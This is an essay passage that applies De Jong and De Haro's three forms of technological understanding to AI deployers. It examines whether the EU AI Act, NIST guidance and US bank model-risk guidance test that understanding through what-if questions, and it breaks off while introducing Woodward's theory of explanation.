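# What-if questions as a test of whether deployers understand their AI systems

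## What does it mean to understand a technology?

Understanding a technology means different things for different people. A taxi driver can understand a car well enough to drive it for a living but not know what to do when it breaks down. A shipyard owner can know in detail what each vessel can do but not know how to sail one. Eline de Jong and Sebastian De Haro (2025) begin with these two examples in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*. They conclude that "understanding" covers several abilities, and that a person's role and goal determine which abilities they need and to what degree.

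A hospital, bank or government office that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system under its own authority is a *deployer*, while the provider develops or supplies the system. A deployer can run a system every day without being able to say what would happen if the inputs changed, the provider replaced the model, or someone used the system for a new purpose. De Jong and De Haro, of the University of Amsterdam, distinguish three forms of technological understanding and propose testing each with its own kind of *what-if question*, a question about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. They developed the account for physical devices such as lasers and medical scanners. Whether it also works for AI depends a good deal on their concept of understanding, which they take from the philosophy of science.

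### Understanding as the skill of using a theory

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what understanding a phenomenon requires beyond having a correct explanation of it. On the usual view, which *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) takes as its starting point, the explanation must also be accessible to the scientist. Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, and his colleague Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that an explanation is accessible to scientists who can *use* the theory behind it. De Regt developed this idea in a 2017 book. For example, someone may know that the planet is warming and that carbon dioxide is the main cause. In De Regt's sense, that person understands the warming only if they can use a theory to explain how the gas causes it.

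The theory therefore has to suit the people who use it. De Regt calls a theory intelligible when it has qualities that scientists value because they make the theory easier to work with. By his test, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. A physicist who knows the kinetic theory of gases can tell without calculating that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will strike the walls harder and more often. De Regt's full criterion is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself.

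The qualities that make a theory intelligible vary with the period and the community. Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Many mid-nineteenth-century physicists agreed, but quantum theory later made this demand untenable as a general rule. De Regt does not conclude from this that understanding is a matter of taste. Within a community, a scientist either can or cannot foresee what follows from a theory, and others can check.

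*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a largely admiring review of De Regt's 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that his test gives only a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible in ways that involve no qualitative reasoning, and that it is unclear what it takes for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. A more damaging objection is that De Regt treats agreement with observation as a value that scientists may weigh differently from case to case, so a just-so story invented after the fact could qualify as understanding. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), De Regt deliberately makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition, so that idealised and even fictional models can help people understand. This seems right for physics, where students learn a good deal from frictionless planes. It fits less well for someone in charge of a machine,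 who may have a clear and usable picture of how it works that is wrong in the one situation where it matters.

### From theories to artefacts

De Jong and De Haro apply De Regt's idea to technology by analogy. A scientist uses a theory to explain a phenomenon, and a designer or user employs an artefact to exploit a phenomenon for a practical end. In both cases, the person has to know how to get something out of a tool. They present the analogy as a heuristic that proves nothing by itself. Their preprint dates from March 2025, and the final version, *Technological Understanding*, appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in March 2026.

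For the analogy to be of any use they need a precise idea of what an artefact is. They start from the work of Peter Kroes, who held that a technical artefact has a physical side and an intentional side, the material thing and the function that people give it. De Jong and De Haro split each side in two. On the physical side there is a structure *X*, which produces a phenomenon *P*. On the intentional side there is a direct aim *a*, which is what the artefact itself delivers, and an ultimate aim *A*, the purpose outside the artefact that this serves. In a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner the four parts look like this:

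- *X*, the structure, includes the main superconducting magnet, the shim coils that correct unevenness in the magnetic field, and the gradient system that picks out the region of tissue to scan.
- *P*, the phenomenon, is the digital image considered purely as a physical product, before anyone has interpreted it. Several smaller phenomena lead up to it, among them the magnetic field itself, the polarisation of protons in the tissue and the resonance signal that results.
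- *a*, the direct aim, is to produce medical images of the inside of the body, to a set specification, for a doctor to interpret.
- *A*, the ultimate aim, is to examine organs, tissues and the skeleton non-invasively.

De Jong and De Haro describe the phenomenon and the direct aim as two sides of the same coin, because the direct aim is the phenomenon seen as something that somebody wants. The ultimate aim, *A*, is less closely tied to the phenomenon. They write the artefact as a triple, *t* = ⟨*X*, *P*, *a*⟩, and leave out *A* because people can want non-invasive examinations whether or not anyone has built a scanner, and because one artefact can serve several purposes. The artefact remains the same as long as *X*, *P* and *a* stay the same.

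Separating the direct aim *a* from the ultimate aim *A* also shows how a technology can fail without malfunctioning. The direct aim is usually one way of approaching the ultimate aim, and often a partial one that people accept as good enough. A scanner can produce flawless images that do little for the diagnosis, and an AI model can produce accurate risk scores while hospital deaths do not fall. How well *a* serves *A* is a normative question, according to De Jong and De Haro, and knowing only the machine is not enough to answer it.

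The analogy breaks down in one place, as the *Synthese* paper acknowledges. A scientist who wants to explain a phenomenon has to take it as given, but a designer can drop a phenomenon that doesn't do the job and look for another. Developers of quantum computers, for example, are still trying out different physical effects in the hope that one of them will support a large and reliable machine. In the paper's terms, they have to decide which *X* to build for which *P* to achieve *a*. They need an explanation of quantum physics to decide this, but the explanation alone is not enough.

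De Jong and De Haro state two criteria, both modelled on De Regt's. Under their Criterion for Technological Understanding, people technologically understand an aim *A* if they can realise it by using a technological artefact *t*. Under their Criterion for Intelligible Technological Artefacts, *t* is intelligible for a subject *S* in a context *C* if *S* can recognise, in qualitative terms, the characteristic consequences of operating *t* without operating it.

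A person understands the aim rather than the device, just as a scientist uses a theory to understand a phenomenon rather than the theory itself. Strictly speaking, then, a radiologist understands how to examine a body non-invasively by means of a scanner, although De Jong and De Haro allow "understanding a technology" as an informal phrase. The scanner must still be intelligible to the radiologist. An experienced technician can anticipate how a change in the magnetic field or the radiofrequency pulses will alter the image, and which settings will bring out soft tissue, without running every possible scan. Similarly, a person with an umbrella can foresee that it will keep off the rain and that a strong wind will make it less effective. De Jong and De Haro judge that nobody yet has full technological understanding of how to speed up drug discovery with a quantum computer, however well physicists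 understand superposition, because no fully functioning machine exists with which to achieve that aim.

The criterion for understanding is too generous on its own, because a person who presses a button on instruction realises the machine's aim just as an expert does. In their follow-up preprint, De Jong and De Haro offer a rewording that closes this gap, under which a person must realise the aim by means of an *intelligible* artefact. The criterion for intelligibility therefore separates people who understand from people who merely get results, by requiring them to say what the machine would do without running it.

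By De Jong and De Haro's definition, people have technological understanding if they can see how to achieve an aim with the help of an artefact. They count only the cognitive part of using it, which answers the worry that the account demands too much physical skill. Cutting metal with a laser, for example, takes physical skill as well as knowledge of what the beam will do, but a person can understand the laser without being good at handling it.

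Michael Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* holds that this practical kind of understanding requires skills, not just abilities. For Stuart, a skill is specific to a particular task. People can learn it, have some control over when they use it, and must be responsible for having it. De Jong and De Haro use "ability" and "skill" more or less interchangeably, and define an ability as the potential to perform an action. A person who picked up the right expectations by luck would seem to qualify under their definition, but would not under Stuart's. Zhu (2025), in *A Call for Technological Understanding*, uses the term "technological understanding" for the way people make sense of artefacts while interacting with them, which shifts with context and history. This notion concerns what devices mean to their users, and is of little use to anyone who wants a test, because a person could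 find a device deeply meaningful and still be unable to predict anything about it.

### Three forms of technological understanding

De Jong and De Haro intentionally use a vague expression, "using" an artefact, which covers operating a machine, designing one and thinking of something to do with one. They make it more definite by considering whether the ultimate aim and the artefact are each fixed or open when a person starts work. If both are fixed, the person only has to operate the artefact for its usual purpose. If the aim is fixed and the artefact is open, the person has to come up with an artefact, which is design. If both are open, the person has to find an aim and a technological response to it at the same time, which they call innovation.

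| Form | Ultimate aim *A* | Artefact *t* | The person realises *A* by | *t* must be intelligible in terms of its |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (operational understanding) | fixed | fixed | operating *t* | practical results |
| Design (technical understanding) | fixed | open | designing *t* | inner workings |
| Innovation (functional understanding) | open | open | devising *t* | capabilities |

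*Operational understanding* is knowing how changed circumstances affect an artefact's performance and its proper use. The operator thinks mainly about the direct aim, and needs to know about *X* and *P* only so far as this helps in using the thing. Most people can send an email with no idea of how a processor works, but a crane driver cannot work safely without some grasp of gravitational forces. De Jong and De Haro add that an operator must know why something is so, not only that it is so. A driver who knows that petrol will ruin a diesel engine, but has no idea why, falls short of operational understanding. Many competent motorists would presumably fail this requirement. De Jong and De Haro soften it by making the number of such why-questions an operator must be able to answer depend on the circumstances.

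*Technical understanding* is knowing how changes to the artefact's structure affect its performance. The designer reasons from *X* to *P* and then to the aim. The depth required varies by role. For example, an electrical engineer who designs a lift needs to understand it more deeply than the technician who repairs it.

*Functional understanding* is knowing what an artefact can do and which aims it suits. Engineers who had worked with radar used the technology to heat food, which led to the microwave oven. Others adapted MRI, a medical technology, to assess food quality, and before the combustion engine some inventors tried to put railway steam engines into road vehicles. People who do this design the connection between an artefact and an aim, and need not design the artefact itself. They must therefore know the aim, and the society in which people pursue it, better than an operator or a designer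 usually does. De Jong and De Haro include in this group both the visionary who thinks of a new use and the assessor who judges whether it is a good idea.

The aim and the artefact can each be fixed or open, which gives four combinations, but the table has only three. The missing one is the case in which somebody already has an artefact and is looking for an aim. De Jong and De Haro classify this as innovation, but give a different reason in each paper. In the *Synthese* paper, they say that finding a new purpose for an existing device means thinking up a relation between the two, which is what innovators do anyway. In the follow-up, they go further and deny that the artefact is fixed in such a case. They argue that formulating an aim already means selecting an artefact for it, whether by taking an existing one as it is, adapting one or designing one, so an artefact cannot be fixed while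 the aim is open.

The argument from the *Synthese* paper is the better of the two. An organisation that has signed a five-year contract for a machine and now wonders what else to do with it has a fixed artefact in every ordinary sense. The follow-up argument is also hard to reconcile with De Jong and De Haro's own claim that the artefact and its ultimate aim are logically independent. If a scanner remains the same scanner whatever purpose it serves, it should be possible to hold the scanner constant and vary the purpose. The case is classified as innovation either way, but the reason matters because buying a general-purpose tool first and looking for uses afterwards is a common way to acquire technology, and it puts a buyer who may think of himself as a mere user in a position that calls for functional understanding.

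All three forms come in degrees. The more intelligible an artefact is to a person, the more things, and the more complicated things, the person can do with it. Driving off-road may take more understanding than driving on flat tarmac, and using a computer at work generally takes more than using one at home. There is therefore no general answer to how much understanding is *sufficient*. De Jong and De Haro tie the threshold to the "typical agent", a stand-in for everyone who shares a role and a goal, so the standard is the same for all crane drivers. Expertise also varies with context. The person who designed a machine is an expert in the laboratory but may be an ordinary user of the machine outside it.

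The forms also overlap. A user who employs a device in a way that nobody foresaw is innovating. An innovator who helps to write the specification has begun to design, and designers often have a say in the aim. The crane driver, too, needs a little of the designer's knowledge. De Jong and De Haro present the three forms as logical options that bring out which kind of understanding matters most in a given situation, rather than as types of people. This is sensible, but it makes the scheme harder to use in an assessment, because the job title alone will not tell an assessor which form of understanding to look for, and many jobs will require a mixture.

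### Comprehension and enabledness

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival scheme, drawn from research on explainable AI (XAI), the attempt to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It distinguishes two types of understanding that a person can gain from a successful explanation. *Comprehension* is knowing that something is the case, and a person can put it into words. *Enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something, and part of it may be tacit. Either type can be shallow or deep, with a gradual transition between the two levels, which gives a diagram with four fields.

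The main example is a short computer program that uses a loop to print the song "99 Bottles". A counter starts at 99, and while it is above zero the program prints a verse and lowers the counter by one. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the indented lines repeat while the condition holds. With deep comprehension, the learner also sees that those lines change the number the condition depends on, and may notice that the program will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but rearranging the program to fix the grammar takes deep enabledness.

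A person can have deep enabledness but shallow comprehension, or the reverse. Many native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but could not explain the difference. A student of English may know every rule about these two tenses but be unable to use them in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues regard extreme cases of either mixture as rare, because trying things out deepens comprehension, and learning how something works makes a person more adaptable in using it. However, when a skill becomes automatic, the knowledge behind it can become harder to put into words, even as the person gets better at the task. Buschmeier and colleagues speak of *agency*, the capacity to control a situation and adapt it to one's own goals, only where both types of understanding are well developed.

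*Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how some members of the same group tried to measure the two types of understanding separately. Trained assistants explained the board game *Quarto!* to 104 people who did not know it. Players take turns placing pieces on a grid of sixteen squares, and each player chooses the piece that the opponent must place next. Some participants heard mainly about the pieces and the rules, some mainly about strategy and purpose, and some heard an explanation that connected the two. All then answered agree-or-disagree items, which measured comprehension, and picked moves in pictured game situations, which measured enabledness. Comprehension was the same in all three groups. Enabledness was somewhat higher after the combined explanation (p = .030, with about 4.5 per cent of the variance explained), but only when the researchers pooled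 the other two groups. The difference was not significant when they compared all three groups.

The result is fragile. The enabledness scale had six items and low internal consistency (0.49), and when Terfloth and colleagues put back two participants they had excluded for inattention, the effect was no longer significant (p = .11). The experiment is therefore at most a hint that knowing-how can improve while knowing-that does not. It also raises a small problem for De Jong and De Haro, whose three forms presuppose that a person can grasp a thing's structure without grasping its purpose, and the reverse. In the *Quarto!* questionnaire, the items on structure and purpose did not separate statistically. But a board game is easy to learn, and its rules more or less reveal its purpose, which is hardly true of a ship.

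Each scheme has something that the other lacks. Buschmeier and colleagues' scheme does not capture the difference between the taxi driver and the mechanic. Both may be deeply enabled, so the diagram would put them in the same field, although neither could do the other's job. Buschmeier and colleagues also say little about whether an artefact is the right means to an end. A person could have deep comprehension and deep enabledness of a loan-scoring system that the bank should never have bought. De Jong and De Haro can easily describe both situations because their definition includes the aim and they ask which part of the artefact a person needs to reason about.

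De Jong and De Haro treat understanding as one ability, which people show both by using a technology successfully and by reasoning about its use. They do not describe how these two can diverge, but Buschmeier and colleagues give good grounds to expect that they will. A veteran operator may react correctly to every fault yet be unable to say beforehand what he would do, while a well-briefed manager may talk fluently about a system she could not run for an hour. Buschmeier and colleagues also distinguish subjective understanding, how well people think they understand something, from objective understanding, how well they do understand it. They expect the mismatch to be worse for comprehension than for enabledness, which is plausible because a failed attempt at doing something is hard to overlook.

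It is unclear where the ability to answer a what-if question belongs in this scheme. Buschmeier and colleagues put it in two places. In discussing the bottle song, they treat being able to say what the program would print if a particular line were changed as a mark of deeper comprehension. Later they describe a bank customer who tries different incomes and loan amounts on an automated lending system until she can predict its decisions, and they call this ability enabledness. Perhaps this is an oversight, but prediction may also belong under both comprehension and enabledness, since a person has to apply what she knows to a new case and put the answer into words.

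### Learned systems and software

The program that prints the bottle song is easy to reason about because a person wrote every step and others can read them. Much of what is now called AI consists of *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Developers set up a model, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers little by little until the outputs fit the examples or score well on some measure. Large models contain billions of these numbers. Anyone with access can print them out, but no single number stands for a rule, and a person cannot tell from reading them what the model will do with a new case. An *opaque model* is one whose inner workings do not let a given person work out how it will behave. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the model. De Jong and De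 Haro make the same point about artefacts in general, noting that a device intelligible to one user may be a black box to another. A small model may be opaque to the office that uses it but clear to the statistician who built it, while the largest models are to a considerable degree opaque even to their developers.

Opacity in this sense does not rule out technological understanding. A person can meet the criterion for intelligible artefacts without looking inside, by recognising the characteristic consequences of using the thing. People can learn a good deal about those consequences from experience, as they do with email. Opacity is a much greater obstacle to technical understanding, because a designer has to reason from the structure to the result, which people cannot do with an opaque model.

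De Jong and De Haro do not claim to have dealt with such systems. In the *Synthese* paper, they note that software always runs on something physical, and they believe their framework, suitably modified, can also be used to study software engineering. They are more guarded in the follow-up preprint, where they write that the account applies directly to physical artefacts and that extending it to software would take further theoretical work, which they do not attempt. They still list generative AI as an example of innovation, and AI-driven medical diagnostics as an example of what an innovator might ask about.

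Their remark about hardware adds little to the account. Knowing why protons align in a magnetic field helps a scanner's designer predict how a different magnet would change the image. The chips that run a trained model also obey physics, but retraining can change the outputs entirely while the physics stays the same. Something other than the hardware would have to serve as *X*, and it is even harder to say what the phenomenon *P* would be.

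## What must a deployer of AI understand, and do the rules test it?

A bank that licenses a credit-scoring model from a software company is much like the crane driver in De Jong and De Haro's account. Somebody else built the model, and the bank uses it for its usual purpose. But the bank's staff also adjust the model, and its managers decided what to use it for, so between them they need operational, technical and functional understanding, though not all to the same depth.

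### The deployer's mix of roles

The loan officers who read the scores are operators, and they need operational understanding. This means knowing how circumstances affect a score, for example that it may be less reliable for someone who has just moved to the country and has little credit history. It also means knowing when to put the score aside and review an application by hand.

Somebody at the bank also has to choose the cut-off score below which it refuses a loan. Suppose that 400 out of 10,000 applicants score just below the cut-off, and one in ten of them would fail to repay. If the bank lowers the cut-off enough to admit them, it makes 400 more loans and 40 of those are not repaid, even though the model hasn't changed. The person who moves the cut-off needs enough technical understanding to know how a change to the system affects its results. A change of data supplier can matter even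 more. If the old supplier reported income after tax and the new one reports it before tax, every applicant appears to earn more.

Deployers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often change more than this. They write standing instructions, called the system prompt, connect the model to company documents, and may give it tools to send emails or change a customer's record. An instruction to keep answers short can lead the model to leave out a warning, and a model that can send emails can act on a wrong answer.

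It seems better to count everything that produces the decision as the artefact, including the cut-off, the prompt and the data feeds. Moving the cut-off is then part of design. One could object that the artefact is the model alone, which would make the cut-off a setting, like those on a scanner, and choosing it part of operation. But the provider's accuracy figures do not cover what the bank has added, so only the bank can find out how the whole system behaves.

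The bank also chooses the purpose. Its managers decided that buying scores (the direct aim) was a good way to make loans that people would repay (the ultimate aim). That decision should have drawn on functional understanding. If they later use the same scores to screen job applicants, they are innovating in De Jong and De Haro's sense, even though the software has not changed. A model that ranks borrowers well may not predict who will turn up for work on time.

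Routine operation ends when somebody changes something the provider held constant when measuring the system's performance, whether the configuration, the kind of case it handles or its purpose. It can also end without anyone at the bank doing anything, because a provider may update the model remotely. After such an update, even a loan officer who only reads scores faces a question about changed structure.

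In a large organisation, different people do these jobs. Each may understand their own part well, yet none of them may know that the cut-off they agreed on two years ago was based on the old income data.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats all these people as one deployer. Its definition, quoted in a guide by VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, covers any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. Most of the duties that concern understanding apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

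The Act draws its own line between using a system and altering it. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A deployer can therefore go well beyond routine operation without becoming a provider. For example, a bank that moves its cut-off within the range the provider allows is still legally a deployer, but it already needs technical understanding.

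The EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full online and which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the articles on instructions for use, human oversight and the duties of deployers without rewording them. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where these articles do not apply directly. As of December 2026, therefore, the only one of these duties that applies is AI literacy, which the Omnibus weakened.

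#### AI literacy

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Under the new text, they must take measures to "support the development" of this literacy, taking into account what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

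The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Taken strictly, informed deployment would include functional understanding, since it means knowing whether to use a system at all. In practice, organisations can meet the duty with much less. The European Commission said in its 2025 questions and answers on Article 4 that organisations do not have to measure what their employees know, although it warned that having staff read the instructions might not be enough. It was commenting on the stricter wording, so the point about measurement applies even more strongly to the new wording. Organisations do not need a certificate either. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*, a training vendor's guide, quotes the Commission's advice that they can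 keep an internal record of training and other guidance.

#### Instructions for use

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that deployers can understand. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. They must also describe any future changes to the system that the provider had decided on by the time of the first conformity assessment.

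Providers thus have to write down the answers to some what-if questions. If the instructions warn that scores are less accurate for applicants with a short credit history, a loan officer can look up what to expect from such a case. But a list of known circumstances does not help much with a case that nobody foresaw. The provider's duty also ends once it has supplied a clear and correct document, and nobody has to check whether the loan officer can apply it.

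#### Human oversight

The Act comes closest to De Jong and De Haro's idea of understanding in its rules on human oversight. *Article 14*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations. They should also be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or stop the system. This is mostly operational understanding. A person cannot sensibly decide to override a recommendation without some idea of what would happen if they let it stand.

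However, Article 14 puts this duty on the provider, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could satisfy it with a well-designed screen and a good manual even if the overseer at the bank never understood either. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, puts the matching duty on the bank. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. To do this in time, someone has to foresee what would happen if the bank kept using the system.

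The Act does not specify how a deployer should prove that its overseers are competent. According to an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, organisations tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart is evidence of authority, which is only one of the things Article 26 requires. More detail may come. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has issued a guide to human oversight for use until European standards are ready, and it mentions a draft standard on logging, transparency and oversight. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Article 26. These could set out a method of assessment, but the Commission is not required to include one.

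#### Questions that deployers may have to answer

Under Article 27, some deployers will have to answer something like a what-if question in writing. Before they first use a high-risk system, public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and what they will do if it does. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, is to produce a questionnaire for this assessment. Of these duties, only this one requires much functional understanding, because the deployer has to consider its own use of the system and the people affected. Even so, a bank can give a good plan, such as suspending the system and notifying the authorities, without being able to say what would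 make the system fail.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office's inspectors the power to ask staff for oral or written explanations and record their answers, and the Office can impose periodic penalties to obtain correct and complete answers. An inspector could presumably use this power to ask an overseer what the system would do with a different applicant. But the power covers only a narrow set of systems, chiefly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and those in very large online platforms and search engines. It extends to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking, so it doesn't cover a bank that bought its scoring model from another company. The questions must also concern the subject of the inspection, so inspectors can use them to investigate suspected breaches but not to regularly test anyone's understanding.

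### Guidance in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under item MAP 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document processes for the proficiency of operators and practitioners with a system's performance and trustworthiness, along with any relevant technical standards and certifications. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from a European think tank, overlooks this item and describes the NIST framework as recommending only that personnel receive risk training relevant to their duties.

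MAP 3.4 goes further than the AI Act by using the word "assess", but it is unclear whether an organisation should assess its people or only how it trains them. NIST's companion playbook suggests developing certification procedures for operating a system within a defined context, with information about what lies beyond its limits. An operator who could explain what happens beyond those limits would be answering what-if questions. But NIST sets no questions or pass mark, and the framework is voluntary.

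American banks used to have fuller guidance on models bought from vendors. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter SR 11-7 advised them to obtain evidence from the vendor of how the product worked and what its limits were, and to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the contract ended or the vendor went out of business. Because vendors often withhold code details, the letter suggested that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, in which analysts make small changes to a model's inputs or settings and check whether the outputs stay within the expected range. This in effect puts what-if questions to the model instead of to a person, so a bank can learn a great deal about the model but little about whether its loan officers could have predicted the result.

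That letter is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators on 17 April, replaced it and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegAlert's summary, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lists oversight of vendors, independent challenge and documentation among the guidance's main elements, and says the agencies require banks to adopt such practices. "Require" is too strong, because one of the three agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

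The new guidance also leaves out the systems that banks probably find hardest to predict. According to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, the guidance does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that advises borrowers. For the models it does cover, the most promising element is independent challenge, in which informed people who did not build a model question its assumptions and limits. They could easily ask the model's owner what would happen in a recession, but the bank decides whether they do.

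| Rule | Main form of understanding | Evidence that would normally satisfy it | Must anyone answer a what-if question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (literacy) | Operational, in general terms | Record of training or guidance | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 (instructions) | Operational, with some technical | Document from the provider | No, but the provider must write some answers down |
| AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | Operational | Design of the system and its documentation | No |
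| AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Operational | Not specified; probably training records and a written assignment of oversight | No |
| AI Act, Article 27 (impact assessment) | Functional | Written assessment | Partly, about the deployer's own response to harm |
| NIST, MAP 3.4 | Operational | Documented process for proficiency | Only if the organisation chooses |
| US bank guidance (2026) | Technical and functional | Validation, independent challenge and documentation | Only if the bank chooses |

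Technical understanding hardly appears in the European rows, although deployers often alter their systems. The drafters seem to have assumed that a deployer either uses a system as supplied or changes it so much that it becomes a provider.

### What AI literacy tests measure

A regulator that wanted to test deployers' staff would find few suitable instruments. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy scales by the education researcher Tomáš Lintner, who found that the validated ones were for students and the general population. Researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity, and none across cultures. Thirteen of the sixteen scales relied on self-ratings, and only three used tasks or questions to measure what people knew.

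The AI Literacy Scale that Wang, Rau and Yuan published in 2022 is a typical self-rating questionnaire. People rate how far they agree with twelve statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, including one that they can choose the most appropriate AI product for a particular task. The scale's internal consistency is good (0.83), which means that people who rate themselves highly on some statements tend to do so on the others, but it doesn't show whether they would choose the right product. Although that statement is about functional understanding, the answer measures what Buschmeier and colleagues call subjective understanding, which is how well people think they understand.

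Questions with right and wrong answers avoid this problem, but a general test would still miss most of what matters to a deployer. Someone may know what training data are but not that the bank's model does badly with recent immigrants. A loan officer who has worked with the model for years may know this but fail a question about neural networks. De Jong and De Haro's criterion concerns the consequences of operating a particular artefact, so any test of whether someone meets it has to be about that artefact.

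Certificates and badges are nevertheless spreading. Interface describes a British scheme that gives people a government-backed digital badge for completing short online courses. The government's benchmark applies to the courses, but the badge is meant to show employers that the holder is competent. Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026) reports that the EU plans to pilot an AI literacy certificate for 15-year-olds in the 2027/28 school year. A bank that later hires one of these pupils may have no duty to check whether she understands its scoring system.

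### Whether to require a test

The EU had reasons for leaving the method open. In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) explain that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy would not suit all types of providers and deployers and creates an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. They add that literacy should be a strategic priority with or without legal sanctions. Deployers do differ in what they need. An accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter, for example, does not need an examination. AI use also varies with firm size and country. Interface quotes Eurostat figures for 2025 showing that one in five EU firms with at least ten staff used AI, compared with 55 per cent of large firms, and that national figures ranged from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark.

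A system-specific test also costs money, because someone has to write the questions, establish the correct answers and do both again when the provider changes the model. A small firm with a dozen AI tools could spend more on testing than on the tools. A bad test may also be worse than none, because it gives managers a reason to stop worrying. Interface similarly thinks certificates would become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses if they came before a validated way of measuring literacy.

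A training record is evidence only that training took place. Interface makes the same point and adds that assessments could provide evidence of whether understanding improved. It also found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. If that is right, organisations are buying courses, and governments are promoting them, with little idea of whether they work. The lack of validated tests is a poor reason to put off testing indefinitely, because tests have to be used before they can be validated.

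The argument from proportionality is good for general AI literacy but much weaker for the people who oversee high-risk systems. The objection in the recital is to a strict duty on *all* types of deployers, and the recital gives no figures for the burden. It does not show that a bank would find it too expensive to question the few people who can overrule its credit model. Article 26 already requires these people to be competent, so a test would add a way to check whether they are, and questioning them would probably cost little compared with the system.

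Interface's own proposal is close to this. It divides staff into three cumulative tiers by how they work with AI. For general staff, a record of awareness training is enough. People who need AI for their jobs should have training specific to the system, with a written rationale linking it to their roles and risks. Only those who operate or oversee high-risk systems need a documented assessment of competence, at least once a year or whenever the system changes. They should be able to recognise malfunction and drift (a gradual decline in performance as conditions diverge from those in the training data), detect bias, and know when and how to intervene.

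This distributes effort sensibly, and tying the assessment to changes in the system deals with the Monday-morning update. But nearly everything on the list is operational understanding. Interface also puts the procurement of high-risk tools in the top tier. Buyers would have to show that they can spot drift and tell high-risk uses from prohibited ones, but not that they know whether the tool works well for their intended purpose. The list also doesn't mention what happens when the deployer itself moves a cut-off or rewrites a prompt.

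## Why would answering what-if questions show understanding?

An assessor who wants to know whether a bank's overseers understand its scoring model could ask them what-if questions, as De Jong and De Haro recommend. Their reason comes from the philosophy of science, where the link between such questions and understanding began as a theory of explanation.

### From explanation to understanding

The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on. In his sense, an outcome depends on a factor if some *intervention* on that factor would change the outcome. An intervention is a change to the factor that could affect the outcome only through that factor. A barometer usually falls before a storm, so its reading helps forecast storms. But pushing the needle down would not cause a storm, so the reading does not explain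 the storm.

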